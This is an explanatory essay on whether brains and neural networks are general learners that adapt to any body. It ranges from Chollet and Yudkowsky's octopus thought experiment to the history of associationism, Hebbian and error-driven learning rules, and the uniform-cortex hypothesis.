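# The "plug-in brain" picture of learning: is a neural network a general learner that adapts to any body?

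## What the picture claims

The plug-in brain picture treats a brain or an artificial neural network as a general learner that can be connected to any body and, given feedback from the results of its actions, will acquire whatever behaviour the feedback favours. The name is not an established term, but the view is common among people who build AI systems. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, wrote that many researchers implicitly think of the mind as a "randomly initialized neural network" that starts blank and gets its skills from training data, a view he considers a fallacy. Whether he is right depends on which of several easily confused claims is meant.

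An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called connection weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next units. The weights determine the network's output for a given input. Before training they are usually random, so the output is useless. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, in small steps. In one common form, a program compares the network's output with a known right answer and shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. In reinforcement learning, the network's output is an action, and the program uses a score called the reward instead of a known right answer. It changes the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Researchers call the resulting function from observations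 to actions a policy.

In a brain, the connections between neurons act roughly like the weights. According to Hebb's rule, one old proposal about how they change, a connection strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. "Feedback" means any signal about results that changes the learner, including reward, error and the sensory consequences of a movement.

### Three claims that can come apart

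The plug-in brain picture combines three claims. The general learning claim is that one learning process, applied everywhere, accounts for most abilities. The body independence claim is that the learner starts with little or nothing that depends on having a particular body. The feedback claim is that feedback determines what the learner ends up doing. Each claim could be true of a creature even if the other two were false.

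A brain can be a general learner and still start out fitted to a particular body, with some behaviour that feedback does not determine. For example, an animal's whole brain might run a single learning rule that accounts for most of what the animal can do. Its connections at birth could still suit four legs and a tail, and a few of its inborn movements could persist however much they were punished.

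A brain could be independent of any body even if the general learning and feedback claims were false. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain's design bears on AI safety, describes a useful example in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (last revised January 2026). He uses "learning from scratch" for any system that starts out useless to the organism and becomes useful only by learning. He notes that 50,000 parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, could run 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms and still meet this definition, though he doubts that they do. Such a brain would contradict the general learning claim, but it would still be independent of any body if none of its algorithms or wiring assumed anything about limbs or eyes. The feedback claim could also fail if each part settled on whichever passable habit its random starting weights happened to produce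 first, because two such brains could then receive the same feedback and behave differently.

The feedback claim can also be true without the rest of the picture. The superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem, contains maps that line up sights, sounds and eye movements, so that an animal looks straight at a flash or a noise. When an animal wears prism glasses, which shift its view sideways, the maps adjust to correct for the shift. Byrnes guesses that each missed target produces an error signal that shifts the maps slightly, and that the mechanism may have as few as eight adjustable parameters. If so, feedback determines where the eyes end up pointing. But the mechanism does only one job, and it would be useless in a creature without movable eyes. If an animal's brain consisted entirely of such mechanisms, the feedback claim would be true of it, but the rest of the picture would be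 false.

Finding that every area of the cortex runs the same learning procedure would support the general learning claim, but it would not settle whether the starting connections are set up for a body with hands.

### What the starting state contributes

Behaviour after training depends on several things at once, and it helps to write them down:

B = F(s, m, w, f, t)

B is the learner's behaviour, s its initial state (its wiring, starting weights and anything else present before learning), m its body, w the world around it, f the feedback, and t the amount of experience. B describes what the learner does rather than its weights because two networks with different weights can compute the same function.

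In the strong version of the picture, s makes no difference after training: two learners with the same body, world and feedback will behave alike however they started. In the weak version, s does make a difference, but the gap between the two learners shrinks towards zero as t grows. The strong version cannot be literally true, since a system whose weights cannot change keeps its first behaviour. A fair comparison therefore gives both learners the same working learning procedure and varies the rest of the starting state. The weak version is much easier to believe, but it is less informative unless someone specifies how much experience the fading takes, since it is compatible with both an hour and a thousand lifetimes.

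The body, m, stays in the formula on either version. If copies of one untrained network are connected to a four-legged robot and a snake-like one, and both are rewarded for moving forward, the first will walk and the second will slither if training succeeds. The network had nothing about legs built in, yet its behaviour depends on whether its body has them. So the fact that bodies shape behaviour does not refute the picture. The philosopher Andy Clark makes a related point about theories of embodiment, the dependence of thinking on the body. In *Pressing the Flesh* (2008), he grants that knowing how to row means knowing how to do it with arms and legs like ours, and that creatures with very different bodies would tend to think different things, but he finds none of this interesting as philosophy or science. Evidence about s would count against the picture if it showed that learners start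 out fitted to one body and that the fit continues to matter after long experience in another.

### Blank slates, plasticity and other materials

The blank slate, a doctrine philosophers associate with John Locke, holds that our knowledge comes from experience delivered through the senses. It sounds like the plug-in brain picture but is in one respect more extreme. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long defended innate structure, argues that much of what a creature has at birth consists of ways of learning rather than specific knowledge. His example, in Marcus (2018), *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, is a learning mechanism: Noam Chomsky's "language acquisition device", the best-known proposal for something innate in the human mind. Byrnes lists what could be innate in a brain region that learns from scratch: rules for changing connections, rules for producing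 outputs, a large-scale wiring diagram, and settings such as the speed of learning in each area. A believer in the plug-in brain can accept every item, provided that one process does most of the learning and neither the wiring nor the settings are specific to a particular body.

The feedback can be innate as well. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk magazine, describes the hypothalamus and brainstem as a relatively static set of rules that control what the rest of the brain learns from, and when. On this account, evolution built "a teacher inside the same brain". Byrnes illustrates how this could work with a made-up bird whose brainstem can judge what a good song sounds like but contains no recipe for singing one. A general learner works out how to sing it by trial and error. Every bird of the species might end up with much the same song, and observers would rightly call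 the song innate, although each bird learned it.

A built-in teacher creates a difficulty for body independence. A rule that rewards an infant for sucking works only if the infant has a mouth. Whether a brain with that rule counts as body-independent depends on whether the teacher is considered part of the learner or part of what the learner plugs into.

To a neuroscientist, brain plasticity means that something in the brain, often a connection between neurons, changes durably under specific conditions. Byrnes cites a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it wins. This circuit is plastic, but it amounts to a running tally that adjusts one tendency, and nobody would expect it to learn to walk or see. Evidence that adult brains change is therefore weak evidence for a general learner, since much simpler mechanisms change too.

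The picture also differs from multiple realizability, the view that minds can run on any material capable of the right processes. Stapleton notes in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment* that this view follows from functionalism, the theory that something is a mind because of the processes it carries out. Neither the picture nor multiple realizability implies the other. A silicon copy of an adult human brain might think perfectly well but be helpless in an octopus's body, and a learner that could master any body might be possible only in living tissue.

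The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro (2004) distinguishes multiple realizability from an idea often held with it, which he calls the separability thesis, that a humanlike mind could exist in a very nonhumanlike body. He argues against the separability thesis partly from vision. As Clark reports the argument, people move their heads to judge distance, because nearer objects appear to shift more, and Shapiro counts these movements as part of seeing and not merely an aid to it. An organism with a nonhuman body would then have a nonhuman psychology of vision. The plug-in brain picture seems similar to the separability thesis but counts against it, because if a learner takes its habits from whatever body it has, one should not expect to find a humanlike mind in a very different body. A defender of the picture could accept Shapiro's account of vision entirely, and add that infants learn to judge distance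 by moving their heads.

### A human brain in an octopus

Chollet (2017) presents the thought experiment that most strongly challenges body independence. *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* argues against the idea that AI systems could rapidly improve themselves far beyond human ability. In it, Chollet asks whether a newly formed human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the ocean would learn to use its eight limbs, and whether it would survive more than a few days.

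Chollet says nobody can run the experiment, but he expects the transplanted brain to fail and die quickly. Human infants are born with reflexes and templates for learning that match the human layout of senses and muscles, which includes hands that can grab, a mouth that can suck, and eyes on a moving head. The vestibulo-ocular reflex, for example, steadies the gaze when the head turns. Chollet holds that the brain needs these preconceptions to begin taking control of a human body. An octopus presumably has its own set, which the transplanted brain would lack.

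The argument starts from the observation that newborns have reflexes fitted to human bodies. The further claim that a brain with these reflexes could not learn to control another body does not follow from their existence alone. It also matters which part of the brain would fail. Byrnes hypothesizes that the cortex learns from scratch and is useless at birth in any body, while the brainstem and hypothalamus do not learn from scratch and handle whatever useful behaviour a newborn has. If he is right, the infant might die because its brainstem kept sending commands to a mouth and hands that were no longer there. Its death would then be weak evidence about whether the cortex could have learned to control eight arms.

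Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepts that the human motor cortex, the area most directly involved in controlling movement, might be too narrow to learn an octopus's body. He calls this an empirical question and doubts that it matters much. He argues that people sitting at a console could probably learn to drive an octopus-like robot, just as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which their ancestors never did.

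That example is good evidence that human reasoning can deal with unfamiliar machines through a familiar body, but it shows less about body independence than it may seem to. A person at a console still uses human hands and eyes, and somebody has already designed the controls to suit them. The example doesn't show what a brain could do if it were connected to octopus nerves.

Yudkowsky also argues that human motor cortex is not the limit of what is possible. Human brains never evolved in random bodies, so they were not selected to control them. If they had occasionally been put in such bodies during evolution, he would expect people to have a motor cortex that could cope with octopuses. An artificial learner could be trained this way. He imagines a "MotorCortex Zero", named after AlphaGo Zero, the program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go after three days of playing itself.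 After three days of practice on randomly generated bodies, MotorCortex Zero might quickly learn any new body of the same class. In 2017 this was a conjecture with no experiment behind it, though roboticists have since trained single policies on many bodies. The argument also changes the claim being defended, because such a learner would be general across bodies but would still depend on whatever the practice bodies had in common, as the phrase "of the same class" implies.

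In his reply, Yudkowsky also accepts limits to the general learning claim. He expects the visual cortex to contain a good deal of genetic complexity that makes it better at vision than generic cortex would be, and he remarks that a truly blank visual cortex should easily take control of octopus eyes.

### The coin, and the difference between a bias and a limit

Chollet had supported his case with a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied with an example about coins, meant to show that some methods are still more general than others in any world with regularities. He then applied the same example to the motor cortex.

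A learner watches a coin that may be unfair and predicts the next flip. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to do it: after M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The rule follows from initially assuming that every rate of heads between 0 and 1 is equally likely. It gives heads a probability of one half before any flips, and after four heads and no tails it still gives tails a probability of 1/6. A second learner uses the same rule but starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, so its first prediction is 73/100, or 0.73. A third learner predicts 0.73 on every flip, whatever the earlier results. If the true rate is 0.07, and heads come up at exactly that rate, their predictions are as follows.

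| Flips seen | Unbiased learner | Starts with 72 heads, 26 tails | Fixed at 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.078 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.071 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 6,500 | 0.070 | 0.08 | 0.73 |

Yudkowsky wrote that the second learner could learn the true rate of 0.07 "after another thousand rounds". His formula gives an estimate of 0.13 by then, nearly double the true rate. After n flips the learner's error is 66/(100 + n), so it needs 6,500 flips to come within 0.01 of the truth. The unbiased learner needs about 84.

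The second learner has an innate bias, meaning a starting preference that enough evidence will override. The third has an innate limit, which no evidence can override, because it gives probability zero to every rate except 0.73. In Bayesian reasoning, a learner revises its probabilities as evidence arrives. Surprising evidence can dramatically raise its confidence in a hypothesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, "unless it is zero to begin with". The weak version of the plug-in brain picture has the same condition. According to *Essays on Learning and Induction*, two Bayesian learners can be certain that their differences will "wash out" as shared evidence accumulates, provided that they do not assign probability zero to different events.

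An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions to others before it sees the data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes restriction biases, which rule solutions out, from soft biases, which only rank them. His running example is fitting a curve to points. One can forbid complicated curves, or allow them but add a penalty that grows with the complexity of each term. With the penalty, a model that could fit a very wiggly curve still fits a straight line when the points lie on one, and bends the line only when the data require it. In his tests, the penalised model did at least as well as both a rigid simple model and an unpenalised complex one at every dataset size. Wilson also reports that networks with only a preference for rotational symmetry often matched networks that had the symmetry built in, and clearly beat them on data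 where the symmetry was only approximate.

A bias towards two hands and a neck could work in the same way, helping in the usual body while experience could correct it in an unusual one. Wilson's cases are curves, images and molecules, so they don't show whether this happens in people. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate over what language models can teach linguists, similarly argues that the inductive biases of large networks depend less on hard limits on what they could represent than on soft preferences within those limits. The critics had pointed out that every learner has some hard limit, because it can only consider a fixed range of hypotheses. These points can both be true. The issue for the plug-in brain is whether that range includes the solution a new body requires.

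Chollet's later account of innate assumptions has elements of both ideas. He describes a limit when he writes that the assumptions "determine what categories of skills we can acquire", and a useful bias when he writes that they are the source of our ability to generalise and don't hinder it. The coin illustrates the useful side. If the true rate is 0.73, the learner with 72 imaginary heads is right from the first flip, while the unbiased learner takes a dozen flips to get near the answer and a couple of hundred to settle on it. Yudkowsky thinks this advantage is small unless the first few trials matter greatly for survival, which they do for a newborn animal.

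By the same reasoning, a bias can be as deadly as a limit in an unfamiliar body. Coin flips arrive whatever the learner predicts, but an animal gets experience of moving mainly by moving, and it has to stay alive to do that. Biases can also be far stronger than 98 imaginary flips. A learner that started as if it had seen ten million, in the same proportion, would need about 650 million real ones to come within 0.01 of the true rate. Over the first few thousand, it would be almost impossible to distinguish from the learner fixed at 0.73. Chollet predicts only an early death in the octopus's body, which would fit a strong bias as well as it fits a limit. To tell them apart, someone would have to keep the creature alive and see whether it went on improving.

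## Associationism, Hebb and the idea of one learning process

The general learning claim is much older than artificial neural networks. It comes from associationism, the view that learning consists mainly of forming links between things experienced together. Associationism dominated theories of the mind in the English-speaking world from the early eighteenth century to the middle of the twentieth.

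Associationism takes its name from a chapter on the "association of ideas" that John Locke added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1700, though Locke didn't quite hold the view himself. He already believed that every idea comes from experience, but he thought we use reason to trace the natural connections between ideas. He used "association" for the other connections, which form through chance and custom. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind*, he described these as the root of madness.

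In 1739, David Hume extended association to thought in general. He proposed that one thought leads to another because of resemblance, closeness in time or place, or cause and effect. David Hartley's *Observations on Man* (1749) is arguably the first full statement of the general learning claim. Hartley kept only closeness in time, and used it to explain memory, imagination, dreaming, sympathy and the way practice improves skilled movements. He also proposed a physical basis for association, in which sensations set up tiny vibrations in the nerves and, after enough repetitions, the brain could start the same vibrations by itself.

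The main opponents of associationism were Scottish. Thomas Reid and his followers held that people are born with some knowledge and with several distinct mental powers, such as memory and judgment. Dugald Stewart accepted that philosophers might one day find a single principle behind all these powers, but doubted that the associationists had found it.

Associationists did not have to believe in body independence. Alexander Bain, whose 1855 book became a standard work, held that reflexes and basic coordinated movements, such as walking, are inborn. Association could combine and modify these movements but did not have to create them.

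### Thorndike adds consequences

Hartley's theory has no place for feedback. A link forms when two things happen together, whether or not anything good comes of it. Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, brought feedback into the account of learning with experiments he published in 1898. He shut cats in boxes with food in view outside. A cat could open the door by pulling a string or pressing a lever. At first it would claw at the bars and try to squeeze through the gaps until it hit the mechanism by accident. Over repeated trials it escaped faster.

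Thorndike later called his explanation the law of effect. If an animal feels satisfaction just after a response, that response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur there. Discomfort weakens the connection, and stronger feelings change it more. He thought the cat linked the sight of the box with the impulse to press the lever, not the lever with the food, and that escaping merely "stamped in" that link. *A brief history of connectionism and its psychological implications* (Walker, 1992) describes this as a teaching rule and adds that later researchers thought Thorndike was wrong about what his cats had learned. Thorndike came to think that his formula of situation and response covered "learning of any sort".

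John B. Watson, who launched behaviourism in 1913, contributed mainly by removing conscious ideas from psychology, leaving only stimuli and responses. He also held that infants start with a few simple reflexes and no instincts, and that conditioning builds everything else. He boasted that he could turn any healthy infant into a doctor, an artist or a thief if he controlled its upbringing, though he admitted that this went beyond his facts.

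B. F. Skinner treated reinforcement as central to learning. His rats pressed a lever for food, and he studied how different schedules of reward changed their behaviour. He eventually argued that one should explain behaviour by its history of reinforcement, without needing to find a stimulus that triggers it. He extended this to language, social life and culture, which brings him close to the feedback claim in its pure form. Later conditioning experiments showed that animals learn some pairings far more readily than others, which a fully general law of learning would not predict.

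The behaviourists' laws applied to any task and almost any species, but they didn't specify where in the brain learning happens. Karl Lashley, who had worked with Watson, trained rats to run mazes and removed different amounts of cortex from different places. In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), he reported that the loss of performance depended on how much cortex he had removed and hardly at all on where. He used "equipotentiality" to mean the apparent capacity of any intact part of an area to perform the functions of the whole. This extended the idea of general learning from tasks to brain tissue.

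Lashley's evidence that cortical tissue is interchangeable was weaker than it looked. He accepted that rats need their visual cortex to tell patterns apart, so the tissue was not interchangeable for every task. Walter Hunter objected in 1930 that a rat in a maze uses sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements, so a large wound anywhere in the cortex would remove something useful. A task that uses the whole cortex can't show that each part could do what the others do.

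### Hebb's rule by hand

Donald Hebb, who had been Lashley's student, wanted to explain learning by connections between cells without tying each memory to one spot in the brain. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), he proposed that a cell gets better at firing another cell if it "repeatedly and persistently takes part in firing it". Walker points out that William James had stated a similar "law of neural habit" in 1890, for brain processes that are active together or in immediate succession.

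Hebb's larger contribution was the cell assembly. If a group of cells often fires together, the rule strengthens the connections among them, until activity in some of them sets off the rest and keeps circulating after the stimulus has gone. Hebb thought an assembly was the physical basis of a simple perception or idea, and a sequence of assemblies was a train of thought. An assembly could be spread over a wide area and contain alternative routes, so it could survive the loss of a few cells, which fitted Lashley's results with rats.

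In its simplest modern form, Hebb's rule is

Δw = η × x × y

Here Δw is the change in the connection weight, η (eta) is the learning rate, and x and y are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons. With a learning rate of 0.1 and both neurons at 1, the change is 0.1, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.6. Suppose the connection links the sight of a hot stove to reaching for it. The weight rises to 0.6 whether the animal finds food there or burns its paw, because the formula has no term for the outcome.

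Adding a reward factor, r, repairs this:

Δw = η × r × x × y

The weight still rises to 0.6 if the outcome is good (r = +1), but it falls to 0.4 after a burn (r = −1). Marvin Minsky built a machine along these lines in 1951, in close consultation with Skinner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* describes it as a network of 40 artificial synapses that simulated rats in a maze. When a simulated rat reached its goal, the operator delivered a reward by hand, and a mechanism strengthened the recently active connections.

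Brains may do something similar. In several brain areas, a connection seems to keep a temporary trace of recent activity, which a later burst of a chemical such as dopamine can turn into a lasting change. The trace matters because rewards usually arrive some time after the action that earned them.

The feedback claim therefore comes from Thorndike, and Hebb's rule alone does not support it. Results can still affect a Hebbian learner in a limited way. If pressing a lever turns on a light, the neurons for the press and the light fire close together, and the rule links them. But it would link the press with a shock just as readily. The animal would learn what goes with what, but it would need something else to make it seek the light or avoid the shock.

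### Turing's child and Rosenblatt's perceptron

Alan Turing brought the idea of reward into computing. In a 1948 report, he described "unorganised machines", networks of simple units connected largely at random, and suggested that the infant cortex is such a machine, which training then organises. One of his designs had a "pleasure-pain system". When its instructions didn't specify what to do, the machine chose at random and recorded the choice provisionally. A pain signal cancelled the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal made them permanent.

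Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing proposed building a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." The child machine would have no legs and perhaps no eyes. Turing thought this mattered little, citing Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that teaching works as long as teacher and pupil can somehow communicate in both directions. This is an early statement of something like body independence, though the example still relied on a human hand, since Keller's teacher spelled words into her palm. Turing also thought rewards and punishments could only be part of the teaching, because each one carries so little information.

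The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt found a more informative signal in the late 1950s. His perceptron was a network with several input units and one output unit. It learned from its errors, measured against known right answers. In the notation above, with t for the right answer, or target, the rule is

Δw = η × (t − y) × x

The table compares the three rules. In every row, the sending neuron's activity is 1, the starting weight is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. The reward is +1 if the receiving neuron's activity matches the target and −1 if it doesn't.

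| Receiving neuron | Target | Weight after Hebb's rule | After Hebb's rule with reward | After the error-driven rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the response is already right, the error-driven rule changes nothing, while Hebb's rule would raise the weight from 0.5 to 1.5 over ten such pairings and continue to raise it with further pairings. The third row separates reward from error. The right response was to fire, but the receiving neuron stayed silent, so neither version of Hebb's rule strengthens the connection. Thorndike's cats were in this position until they bumped into the lever. The error-driven rule raises the weight anyway, but it needs the correct response as a target, and the cats had not been given one.

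Leon Kamin taught rats that a light predicts a shock, then added a sound to the light and continued the shocks. When he later tested the sound alone, the rats had not learned to fear it. Hebb's rule predicts a growing link between the sound and the shock, because they occurred together. In the model that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, learning depends on the difference between what the animal expects and what happens. According to this model, the rats didn't learn to fear the sound because the light already led them to expect the shock. Walker notes that the model's equation is essentially the same as one that the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff proposed for adaptive circuits in 1960.

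Rosenblatt proved that his rule would find a solution whenever the perceptron could represent one, but this condition turned out to be severe. Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a perceptron cannot learn "exclusive or", which requires it to respond when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each input alone would have to push the output past its threshold, so both together would too, when the output should stay off. *Questioning Foundations*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, explains that two extra units between the inputs and the output solve the problem. These "hidden" units were difficult to train because nobody knew what their target outputs should be.

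Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made famous in 1986, calculates an error for each hidden unit from the errors of the units it feeds. Suppose an output is too high by 1, so its error is −1, and a hidden unit feeds it through a weight of 0.5. The hidden unit's share of the error is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The method scales this share by how strongly the hidden unit responds to small changes in its own input. If the unit feeds several outputs, the method adds up its shares. The same calculation runs backwards through the earlier layers. The results show how a small change in any weight would alter the total error, and so which way to adjust that weight. Researchers call adjusting the weights step by step in this way gradient descent.

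A Hebbian connection changes based only on the activity of the two neurons it joins. Backpropagation also requires information about errors several connections away. Since a 1989 article by Francis Crick, many scientists have believed that backpropagation is incompatible with how brains work.

### An error-driven cortex

Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, thinks those scientists are wrong. In his June 2026 preprint, *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, he argues that the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, learns by a close approximation to backpropagation.

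In his theory, the cortex constantly predicts what will happen next. Many connections of ordinary strength run from higher cortical areas to the pulvinar, part of a relay structure deep in the brain called the thalamus, where they produce a pattern of activity that represents a prediction. Every 100 to 200 milliseconds, a few very strong connections from lower areas fire in a burst and impose the pattern of what actually happened. The pulvinar passes on the prediction and then the outcome to the cortex. A cortical neuron's active connections strengthen if the neuron is more active during the outcome than during the prediction, and weaken if it is less active. This change in activity corresponds to (t − y) in Rosenblatt's rule. No separate group of neurons has to carry an error signal, which removes one of the usual objections to backpropagation in the brain.

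The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Jang and colleagues, a team that includes O'Reilly. They stimulated neurons on both sides of a connection, in living tissue in a dish, for two successive periods of 100 milliseconds. After ten repetitions, connections had strengthened if the firing rate rose from 25 to 50 pulses a second and weakened if it fell from 50 to 25. Steady firing at either rate caused no net change, whereas a simple Hebbian account predicts the most strengthening from steady firing at 50, which involves the most joint activity. This is good evidence about what the connection responds to, at least in that preparation. Because the experimenters imposed the rises and falls, it doesn't show that those in a living cortex represent prediction errors.

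O'Reilly's wider argument gives less support to the general learning claim, because it starts by assuming much of it. He first requires any theory to approximate a powerful, general-purpose algorithm known to scale to human-level intelligence. He thinks backpropagation is the only known method that qualifies, and concludes that the cortex must use something close to it. Someone who thinks evolution built much of human ability into the brain's wiring would not accept this requirement. Even in his theory, the brain also learns through a faster process in the hippocampus and the cortex's output neurons, and through reward-driven changes in the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help select actions.

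O'Reilly calls his conclusion "deliberately provocative" and acknowledges that most accounts of learning in the neocortex are Hebbian. In the same month, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild wrote in *The New Associationism* (2026) that AI systems use learning algorithms with "no known biological implementation". The idea that the cortex learns by predicting has wide support, but the claim that it does so by approximating backpropagation in this particular way is still one research group's hypothesis, backed by one closely matched experiment.

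### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

The success of backpropagation revived connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with networks of simple units. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that connectionism had revived associationism's old failure, and they feared it would lead to a psychology hard to distinguish from "the worst of Hume and Berkeley".

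Their objection concerns the structure of thoughts. Anyone who can think that Anna thanked Ben can also think that Ben thanked Anna. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. It's easy to explain if thoughts are built like sentences, from reusable parts in definite roles. But a bare set of links between the ideas of Anna, Ben and thanking is the same for both thoughts, so the links can't account for the difference between them. The same problem arises even with simple statements. James Mill, a follower of Hartley, had explained reasoning as a chain of associations, such as "kings – men – animals". But someone could always think of animals after thinking of kings without judging that kings are animals.

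Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why people who can think one of the two thoughts about Anna and Ben can always think the other. Showing that a network can learn both would not be enough, because a network could presumably be trained on the first alone. They also anticipated the reply that a network can be wired up to run a conventional symbol-processing program. They argued that in that case the program explains the thinking and the associations are only the hardware.

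Some critics reply that human thought is less systematic than the objection assumes. Rescorla argued instead that associations can be richer than Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed, because animals learn to respond to a combination of signals as a unit, not just to each signal in it. Connectionists preferred to answer by building networks. In 1986 Rumelhart and James McClelland had trained one to turn English verbs into the past tense. Its performance changed over training much as children's does, although nobody had given it grammatical rules.

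Nobody had checked whether the network had learned any rules, either. *Questioning Foundations* makes this complaint about several famous networks, but also describes one that researchers did check. István Berkeley and colleagues analysed a network that had learned to classify logical arguments, and found standard rules of logic in its structure. That result fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's view of what reasoning requires. It also helps the general learning claim, which is about how abilities arise rather than what form they take, because a learner does not need to start with rules if error correction can produce them.

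The best recent reply comes from Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who in 2023 trained networks on a long series of related tasks so that they learned how to learn new ones. The networks could then interpret new combinations of familiar elements much as people do. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*, concludes that deep networks have gone a long way towards overcoming the limits of older connectionist models. But Lake and Baroni chose training tasks that rewarded systematic answers, so their result shows that networks can become systematic, not that they must. It is also uncertain whether people must be systematic, since a child's upbringing might teach them to be, as the series of tasks taught the networks.

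### Does deep learning vindicate associationism?

Rothschild thinks the old argument that associative learning is too weak has nearly collapsed. He argues that if today's AI systems are useful models of human learning, they support a modest associationism. Most of AI's famous successes rely on a single kind of learning, in which a system gradually adjusts itself to reduce its errors on particular examples.

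He shows how engineers have recast different problems to make this possible. A language model predicts a missing or upcoming piece of text, and the real text provides the answer. An image generator learns to predict the random noise that a program has added to a picture. It can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. In chess, the result is known only at the end, so a method called temporal-difference learning trains the system to predict how well the game will turn out and corrects each prediction using the next one.

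Rothschild calls this common ground uniformity, and he uses the term fairly strictly. Followers of Bayesian theories also say that all learning follows one principle, but they have to supply a different set of hypotheses for each subject. In deep learning, the same procedure changes the weights for language, vision and games.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that learning from labelled examples doesn't happen in nature, since squirrels don't go to school. Rothschild agrees that nobody hands animals labelled examples, but thinks animals may construct their own. If a brain predicts its next sensation, that sensation serves as the label. The activity of dopamine neurons also resembles the error signal in temporal-difference learning, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some researchers dispute this interpretation.

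Whether this counts as association depends on how we define the word. Gradient descent is gradual and depends on experience, as associationists said learning should be. In a network with no hidden units, it also forms something like a link between a signal and an outcome. Even there, closeness in time between the two is not enough to form the link, as Kamin's experiments with rats showed. Fodor and the psychologist Charles Gallistel think error correction abandons the simplicity central to associationism, while associationism's defenders consider it a refinement.

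The resemblance is much weaker in networks with hidden units. Backpropagation changes connections between units that need not stand for anything the learner has experienced, and the resulting network can contain considerable internal structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a system that learned to predict future frames of Atari games and then practised inside its own predictions. The system learned from associations between actions, images and rewards, but the encyclopedia suggests that describing the model it built as a set of unstructured pairings would be misleading.

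Gradient descent is also too general to be distinctively associative. It could be used to estimate a pendulum's length from a record of its swings, by starting with a guess and adjusting it to reduce the error in the predicted timing. This process would be gradual, error-driven and based on experience, but it would produce a number to use in a law of physics already written into the program, not a link between things experienced together. So the success of gradient training does not vindicate associationism in Hartley's sense. Rothschild uses a looser sense, in which uniformity and gradual error correction are enough, and in that sense he is right about today's AI systems.

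For the general learning claim, it matters more that the learning process is uniform than what it is called, but Rothschild is careful not to conclude much from this uniformity. Engineers still choose an architecture, such as the convolutional networks that process every small patch of an image in the same way, and he says that training visual recognition is feasible only with this kind of structure. Engineers also found clever ways to turn each problem into one of prediction. If a brain works similarly, evolution must have done both jobs, and we could not infer from a single learning rule how much evolution built in. Rothschild adds that the success of AI does not undermine evidence from developmental psychology that infants have specialised biases about number, space and other agents.

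He discusses a proposal by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes and her colleagues (2020) that evolution has concentrated specialised adaptations in perception, attention, motivation and the control of movement, and has left the central processes of learning and inference broadly general. On that view, the general learning claim could be largely true, but the parts of the brain that deal most closely with the body would be the least interchangeable.

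## Why AI researchers took up the picture

Many people who build neural networks took the plug-in brain picture from neuroscience, in particular from the claim that every part of the cortex works in the same way. Few got it from Hartley or Thorndike. Building AI systems then made the claim about the cortex more plausible. The picture was also convenient, because a general learner would save researchers a great deal of work, but that isn't evidence that it is true. The case for it rests on the neuroscience and the engineering.

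### One cortex, one algorithm

In the 1950s the American neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle discovered that the cortex is organised in narrow columns running through its thickness. In the area that handles touch, the cells in one column respond to the same kind of stimulus. In 1978 he proposed that the local circuits of the neocortex process their inputs in much the same way everywhere, an idea known as the uniform cortex hypothesis. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". The hypothesis implies that an area becomes visual or motor because of what it connects to.

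The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* records that Mountcastle added that his idea was unrelated to Lashley's equipotentiality, the claim that one piece of brain tissue could do another's work. Mountcastle's hypothesis requires only that areas treat their different inputs alike, so it could be true even if no area of an adult brain could replace another.

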